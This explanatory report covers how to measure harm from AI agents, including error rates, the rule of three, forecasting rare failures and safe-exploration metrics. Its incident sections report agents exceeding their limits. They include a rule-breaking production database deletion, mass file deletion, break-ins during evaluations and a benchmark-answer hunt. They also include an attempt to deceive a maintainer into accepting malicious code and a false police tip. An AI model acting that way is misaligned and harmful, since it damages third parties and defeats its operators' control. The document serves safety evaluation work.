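Some harms do grow in proportion to the number of actions. If an agent sends customers an unwanted email, each message wastes about the same small amount of someone's time, so 4,000 emails do about 4,000 times the harm of one. Requests to a small website behave similarly until the server starts to struggle, and even requests that only read data add to the harm. In these cases the probability $p$ and severity $d$ hardly vary between actions, and the sum simplifies to $H = npd$. An evaluator should then count only the actions that do the harm, such as emails sent, because the total would include many unrelated actions.

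Counts of actions are also needed as denominators. An agent that deleted the wrong file three times in 100 attempts is much worse than one that did so ten times in 100,000, but a list of incidents would make the second look worse. Pan and colleagues say that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, and that failure counts without it are not rates. They would use published incident reports to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They also want registries to publish how many systems are in use, along with their task-hours or tool calls.

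The choice of denominator affects the comparison. Suppose agents A and B each do the customer job 1,000 times, and A takes two minutes per job while B takes four. On average, A deletes the wrong records 20 times and B does so twice.

| Wrong deletions | Agent A | Agent B | How many times worse A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Per 1,000 actions | 4 | 0.08 | 50 |
| Per 100 hours of running | 60 | 3 | 20 |

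The rate per action makes B look safer than it is. If B made another 25 pointless reads on every job, its rate per action would halve, but the company would lose just as many records. A developer could improve any agent's rate this way. Counting only writes, or only deletions, prevents this.

Rates per hour suit machines that run continuously. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Hourly rates suit software agents less well, because a faster server completes the same tasks in less time, which raises the hourly rate without making any task more dangerous. The rate per task is the most useful for a company choosing between two agents for the same work, because the company has a fixed number of tasks to do. This rate matches the expected loss in the earlier example, which was also ten times higher for A.

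Rates per task carry over to new work only if the tasks are similar. An agent with a 0.2% error rate on small deletions may do much worse on a migration that takes all day. If a report gives harms, tasks, writes and running time separately, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### What a clean record proves

Agents often complete a safety test without doing any harm at all. The observed rate is then zero, but the true rate could still be higher than the company can accept. To find out how much higher, suppose the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the largest rate still allowed satisfies

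$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 actions with no harmful ones, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below about 0.1%. If the agent then takes a million actions, a rate within that limit could still mean up to about 1,000 harmful ones. The true number may well be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that.

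The rule sets a minimum size for a test. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses it to plan experiments and requires a few hundred runs without damage in each test condition before claiming that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number for a 1% rate as 299. To show that the rate of harm is below one in a million, a test would need about three million trials without harm.

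Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a model does harm on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A larger benchmark doesn't solve the problem for the rarest harms. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds of the lower rate if it is half the higher rate and the higher rate is below about 14 in a million.

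This is a reason to use better tests as well as larger ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack gets harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, as much as about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts would at the 0.1% rate. For a database agent, the equivalent would be tasks that make mistakes more likely, such as working with a table full of blank dates.

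The rule also applies only to the kind of trial the tester ran. If 2,990 of the 3,000 clean actions were reads and ten were writes, the test provides much more evidence about the agent's reads than about its writes. Ten clean writes are compatible with a harmful-write rate as high as about 26%.

### Actions in one run are not independent trials

If a tester reports 3,000 clean actions, they probably come from far fewer runs, such as 60 runs of 50 actions each. If the agent understood the task correctly at the start of a run, its next 49 actions were likely to be fine too, so they add little evidence.

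The safer method is to treat each run as one trial. With 60 clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the rate of harmful runs. A million actions would make up 20,000 runs of the same length, of which up to 1,000 could be harmful. If each of these contains one harmful action, the total is 1,000, the same as before. But the 60 clean runs are also compatible with a total of 50,000, which would result if the agent started each harmful run from a false belief and every action in it did harm.

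Runs are not always independent either. Khanal and colleagues cite a customer-service test on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of tasks in a single attempt. It succeeded eight times in a row on 25% of tasks, compared with the roughly 2% expected if every attempt on every task had the same independent 61% chance. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that solves an easy one once will usually solve it again. Sixty runs of the same task therefore give less information about an agent than one run each of 60 different tasks.

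*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats each whole agent session as one trial. It assumes that developers can fix or plan for any type of failure they see in testing, and it calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a type nobody has seen. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The limit remains valid however often developers check it, so they can keep testing and stop as soon as it is low enough.

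The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real coding sessions, in which an AI judge had found 538 types of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to be 95% confident that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a fairly weak guarantee, although the failures include ordinary coding mistakes as well as dangerous ones. A new type also counts the same whether it is a formatting error or a deleted database.

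Some harms require several successful steps, and for these the exposure model can badly understate the effect of extra actions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in order, such as acquiring computing resources and then setting up its own infrastructure. In the paper's example, there are four stages, and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. The researchers ask how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing all four might exceed 1%.

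The answer depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the clean record covers up to 169 attempts, and while the risk is small, ten times as many attempts mean about ten times the risk. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only 10 attempts. The risk then rises with the fourth power of the number of attempts, so ten times as many mean about 10,000 times the risk.

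These results assume that an agent's chance of success at each stage never exceeds what the test measured, whatever happened earlier. In the paper's counterexample, a hidden condition makes every step succeed in 1% of deployments, and every step fails in the rest. Testing either of two steps would show a 1% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives a 0.01% chance of completing both steps, but the true chance is 1%.

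### Forecasting rare failures

Developers cannot run a billion tests before a release, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the observation that a model may answer the same query differently each time. Every query therefore has its own probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. If users send $n$ queries with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

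$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the exposure model without the assumption that all probabilities are equal. A tester can estimate $p_i$ even for queries that have never gone wrong in normal use, by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. Queries with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 would both probably pass an ordinary test, but the first is a thousand times more likely to go wrong.

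Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. To predict how bad they will be, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score increases among the highest scores. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, so a test of 1,000 queries can be used to estimate how bad the worst query in 100,000 would be.

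They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, sent to Anthropic models of the time. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries of the chance of any bad answer across a whole deployment were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The simpler method also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, while theirs did so 34% of the time.

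An error of a factor of 20 is large, but a developer may still be able to use the estimate to judge whether to expect a problem once a year or every day. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and the researchers checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They also tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they used multiple-choice questions, in which a model could choose "delete the logs" from two options without having to delete anything.

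Later methods estimate the small probabilities themselves with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times more likely than the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Such small probabilities matter when a model is asked many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when asked once, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Small changes in the wording of a request could alter the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording is little help in predicting the figure for another.

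*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model's use of computing resources exceeds increasingly high thresholds. This comes close to the risk curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended, because it keeps severe cases separate from mild ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure by searching for it does not reveal how probable it is.

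Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's predictions of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, replaced the last reply with one from the new model, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. When the real rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. A test built from hard cases can be a poor guide to how often failures occur, even if it is good at finding them.

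The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think they can fix.

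Agents make this harder, because one run may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation. OpenAI could not let an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Its researchers instead had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time and records of earlier tool calls. Another AI model did no better than chance at telling the simulated runs from real ones. That is encouraging, although the test used coding work by OpenAI's own employees, and a convincing simulation could still show the wrong result for an unusual command.

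A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new tool, because no old conversation contains a request that would lead the model to use that tool.

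## What kinds of actions have caused harm in real use?

The best-known losses caused by agents came from one or a few writes that took seconds or minutes. Usage data suggest that such writes are a small share of what agents do. Other harms grow with the number of actions. Some agents have also caused real-world trouble while researchers were testing them.

### A million tool calls

For its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. Claude, the company's own model, read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Autonomy is low when the agent follows explicit instructions and high when it works independently.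 Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Some of the groups with high scores were these:

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
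| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic uses the scores to compare groups and does not consider them precise measurements. An agent that checks a system's health all day can be almost fully independent and nearly harmless, while one that moves chemicals under close instruction can be dangerous. The company believes that many of the riskiest calls, including the attempts to steal keys, came from security tests. It could not tell whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades.

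Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, or about 8,000. Most of these were probably harmless, since a company that has an agent email its customers usually wants the emails sent. The figure also depends heavily on Claude's accuracy. If Claude had mislabelled 1% of the reversible calls as irreversible, it would have produced about 9,900 false labels, more than the 8,000 it reported. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the customers' calls.

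About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

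These figures for human involvement are probably too high. In a sample that Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. If irreversible calls involved people as often as other calls did, about 2,200 of the 8,000 had nobody involved, though companies may well require approval more often for irreversible calls.

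Sampling individual calls also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are per task. If ten coding jobs each make 99 reversible edits and eight other jobs each send one email, only 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, but 44% of the jobs include an irreversible call. Anthropic's sample is skewed the same way, because software engineering made up nearly half of it and coding agents tend to make long series of edits. The study also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

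Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Half of the agent's turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It advises against rules that require a person to approve everything, although watching works only if the person has time to step in.

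### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of Cursor, a third-party coding tool, and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

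The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with the backups in the same volume.

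The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane's rules barred the agent from running destructive commands that nobody had requested. When he asked why it had broken the rules, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the live system used the same volume, or read Railway's documentation. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Both missing checks would have been read-only, but a score that counts every tool call would have penalised the agent for making them.

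Railway later recovered everything, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A user who deleted the volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API took effect immediately. Whether the action was reversible therefore depended on whether the agent used the dashboard or the API, which an evaluator could not have learned from the word "delete" in the trace. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

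Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane says every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits the setup process did not make the choice obvious. When other people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported.

Anthropic's average risk scores would probably not have flagged this job in advance. Until the last request, the agent was looking for the cause of a login problem in a test environment, and most calls of that kind are harmless. A user watching the session would not have had much chance to interrupt either.

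### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

A second deletion, in September 2026, is less certain because the only original source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) that the developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but are links to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's working files. While clearing out the old test environment, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary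 folders and deleted what it found through them.

The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were intended, so about 87% of the deletions were side effects. It cannot have chosen the files one by one, since it was removing more than 500 a second. It made one false assumption about what the folders were and applied it to everything inside them.

The developer had used Git, which stores earlier versions of files so that people can restore them, but those versions were on the same computer and the agent deleted them too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept copies elsewhere. Neither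 the number of files nor the number of seconds would have distinguished the two cases.

### Harms that grow with volume

Some agents do harm through actions that would each be harmless alone. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and calls a service that charges two cents per request. If it makes one request every second for ten hours, the bill is $720. An agent that sends hundreds of code submissions to a volunteer project can take up hours of the volunteers' free time. These harms grow roughly with the number of actions, as do the harms from sending unwanted emails or flooding a small website with requests.

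Users complain about agents that do too much. Claude examined half a million times people interrupted Claude Code and attributed 17% of them to the agent being "slow, hanging, or excessive", the second most common reason after correcting it or supplying missing information. That category includes both waiting and wasted work, and most of these interruptions probably prevented nothing worse than a delay or a larger bill.

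Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, in a cybersecurity test at Anthropic, an internal research model could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets instead and eventually broke into a real company's application. During part of the run, it recognised that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack.

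The number of targets mattered here because each one gave the agent another chance to find a vulnerable system. If one system in 9,000 is open to such an attack, an agent that tries 90 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 9,000 has a 63% chance. One success is too little evidence to estimate the real rate, but the exposure model fits this case much better than it fits PocketOS. Limiting the number of targets would have reduced the danger, but limiting the number of commands might not have, because one script can scan thousands of targets.

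Even so, the 9,000 scans and the break-in caused different kinds of harm. Each scan took at most a little of its target's time and attention. The break-in was a separate action against one victim, and its severity depended on what the agent could reach once inside.

### Side effects of evaluations

The scan was one of a series of accidents in which an evaluation affected people who had no part in it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a benchmark. This led Anthropic to examine its own logs, where it found three incidents, the earliest from April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic later counted four, and a wider search of its transcripts found no others as serious. All four came from tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet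 access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an accident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of seven models over 122 runs on simulated computer networks. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

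Staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) confirmed that no real-world harm had resulted. But AISI had learned of the activity from its general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The institute says that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people prevented a worse result.

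AISI warns against generalising from these runs, because the public cannot use the models in that configuration and it is unclear how far the agents believed the situation was real. The 19 actions also came mostly from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one. Because of these limits, the nine-to-one split is weaker evidence for comparing the two models than it appears.

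A much simpler agent caused a side effect by submitting one web form. On 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model submitted. In it, the model posed as a possible witness who had seen someone matching a description, though the page contained no description of the killer. The model's instructions forbade logins, purchases, personal data and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

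The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that US authorities criticised the company for taking so long. A test that scored only whether the agent had completed its invented task would probably have passed the agent, and counting its actions would not have revealed the problem either. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

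Several of these agents overstepped after meeting an obstacle. The PocketOS agent had the wrong credentials, and the agent that scanned 9,000 systems could not reach its target. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic calls it "persistence" when an agent that cannot finish a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. AISI doubts that difficulty fully explains this behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where the permitted solution was available. Still, if every task in an evaluation had a clear permitted solution, agents would have few opportunities to show persistence.

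Testers who want to observe harmful actions also take on some of the risk. They may run the same agent hundreds of times with its safeguards off, and in any run a configuration error could let it reach someone outside the test. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

### What incident reports leave out

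Public reports of accidents don't show how often accidents happen, because they don't include the total number of sessions. Crane lists several earlier deletions by Cursor's agent, including one in which a user lost a dissertation while looking for duplicate articles, and he sees a clear pattern. The list establishes that such deletions happen, but it would look the same whether Cursor's agent deleted the wrong files once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million.

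The number of sessions is also growing. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. If reported deletions doubled over the same period, agents might be no more dangerous per session than before.

Dramatic cases are also more likely to become news. The Reddit post about the 48,000 files drew over 1,400 replies in five days, helped by the agent's message to its user: "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." Other stories have a similar irony, such as *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* and *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, both from Tom's Hardware. An agent overwriting one spreadsheet, which its owner restores in a minute, doesn't make the news. News reports therefore probably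 exaggerate the share of accidents that are sudden and severe.

Some accidents go unnoticed for months. The false tip stayed in the police website's records for nearly 12 weeks, and Anthropic found its earliest break-in about three months late, only because another company's accident had prompted it to look. Less visible accidents, such as a leak of private data or a small error in a customer's account, might never be discovered. Press coverage may therefore make accidents seem more severe than they typically are, and much less common.

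Existing records can mislead about the damage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, notes that Railway helped recover PocketOS's data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue with an AI-generated summary, reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. According to Crane, 30 hours was how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. A researcher who graded severity from the OECD entry alone would overstate the permanent loss.

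Organisations that keep complete logs can calculate incident rates, but these rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which agents had reached outside systems, or about four in 100,000. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8%, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. But AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, while Anthropic's did harm only where someone had connected them by mistake. A fairer comparison would count only runs in which the agent could reach the outside world and use the same definition of an incident for both organisations.

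## What does research on safe exploration count?

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the weakness of counting actions long before language-model agents could delete databases. The systems they train learn by trying actions, some of which do damage. Research on limiting this damage is called safe exploration, and it counts unsafe steps, repairs by people, catastrophes and requests for help.

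### Why trial and error is dangerous

A learner that starts with no knowledge cannot tell a harmful action from a harmless one until it has tried something similar. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first it may flail at random, which would be harmless in a video game but could hit someone working nearby in a factory.

Most theories of learning assume that the agent can always recover, either because someone resets the environment or because every state can be reached from every other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) drops that assumption in an example called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever, and the other leads to low reward forever. The agent gets one try and can't tell the actions apart beforehand, so no method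 of choosing can guarantee a good result.

Training in a simulator avoids the problem if the simulator is accurate. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) doubt that a simulator can be accurate for tasks involving people, because people change their behaviour in response to the AI system.

### Reward and cost as separate signals

The usual formal framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second signal to the reward, called the cost, which records each entry into an unsafe state. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

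$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is a limit the designer sets. Extra steps count against the limit only if they are unsafe.

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. OpenAI's example is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each trip pays $20, and that reckless driving adds three trips and an average of half a collision per day. If the fine is $100, reckless driving earns an extra $60 a day and adds $50 in fines, so the car learns to drive recklessly. A fine above $120 would make reckless driving unprofitable, but the designer doesn't know that figure in advance, and a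 very large fine might teach the car to stay parked.

In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable number of collisions, and the training algorithm finds the fine. Lagrangian methods, a common family of such algorithms, maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost. The fine $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under.

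The limit applies only to an average. With $d = 25$, an agent can meet it by taking 25 unsafe steps in every episode (one attempt at the task), or by taking none in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. Some researchers therefore use stricter rules. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation if it incurs any safety penalty at all. By that count, the first agent has a violation in every episode and the second in 5% of them. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit with a survival constraint that applies at each step.

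### Safety Gym and the cost rate

In 2019, most papers on safe exploration used their own environments and measures, which made methods hard to compare. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed a common test, Safety Gym, with 18 simulated environments that have safety constraints. In each environment, one of three robots has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The simplest robot can only turn and move forwards or backwards, and the hardest to control has four legs.

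The robot has to avoid danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The cost is 1 for any step on which it does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so bumping a vase counts the same as hitting a gremlin. The designers also decide what counts as unsafe. In the easier version of the goal task, hitting the vase in the room does not.

Ray and colleagues report three measures: the average return (total reward) per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate. The cost rate covers the whole of training:

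$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

The first two measures describe how the agent behaves at a given point in training. The cost rate also includes the harm done while the agent was learning.

The researchers tested two ordinary algorithms (PPO and TRPO), a Lagrangian version of each, and an algorithm called CPO that is meant to enforce the limit throughout training. These are the averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1 on each measure:

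| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian version of PPO cut both the cost rate and the return by three quarters. On the four-legged robot, its return was zero. An agent can keep its cost low by achieving nothing, so evaluations need to report task success alongside cost.

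Even a training run that stayed within the limit included many unsafe steps. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025. At that rate, the simpler robots could take 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training, and the four-legged robot could take 2.5 million over 100 million. That many is acceptable in a simulator, but not from a real robot in a factory.

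### A faster learner can do more damage

The total cost of training is the number of steps multiplied by the cost rate. Learning from fewer samples reduces the first number but can increase the second. Consider two invented learners that reach the same final performance:

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to learn the task | 1 million | 3 million |
| Cost rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
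| Total unsafe steps | 100,000 | 60,000 |

A sample-efficiency score would favour A by a factor of three, although A took 40,000 more unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can also mislead, because a long run can average out a bad start. If A practises for another 9 million steps at a rate of 0.005, its total rises to 145,000 unsafe steps, but its overall cost rate falls to 0.0145, which makes it look safer than B.

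*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, found the same conflict in practice between learning quickly and staying safe. The study trained seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps per run. Of the four methods compared during training on the easiest level, P3O had the highest average score for learning quickly, 0.59, compared with 0.51 and 0.48 for two Lagrangian methods. It also exceeded the cost limit by the most on seven of the eight tasks. On a task in which a humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself.

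To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues use cumulative violation, which counts only the cost above the limit. If $C(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ steps of training, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, then

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

A cumulative violation of 0.5 means that the agent's average excess over the limit was half the limit. With a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 24 per episode throughout training has a cumulative violation of zero. An agent with a cost of 0 for half of training and 48 for the other half has the same cost rate, but a cumulative violation of 0.46. The measure therefore reflects instability that doesn't show up in the cost rate. But it gives an agent with a constant cost of 24 the same score as one with a cost of zero. Ray and colleagues preferred to count every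 unsafe step, on the grounds that equal total costs usually mean equal risk.

No method was best across all the tasks in *CRAX*. The standard Lagrangian version of PPO stayed within the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O had the highest reward in eight but broke the limit in seven. When the robots had to learn from camera images instead of direct measurements of their surroundings, no method, safe or not, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

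On the humanoid speed-limit task, three of the four methods broke the limit during training, though all four met it by the end. Testing only the finished agents would have missed these violations.

Instead of learning from violations, an agent can train with a safety filter, which intervenes before the agent does something unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, while the agent performs as well as or better than agents trained with ordinary constraints. But whoever builds the filter must already know a good deal about which actions are unsafe.

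### Counting mistakes and resets

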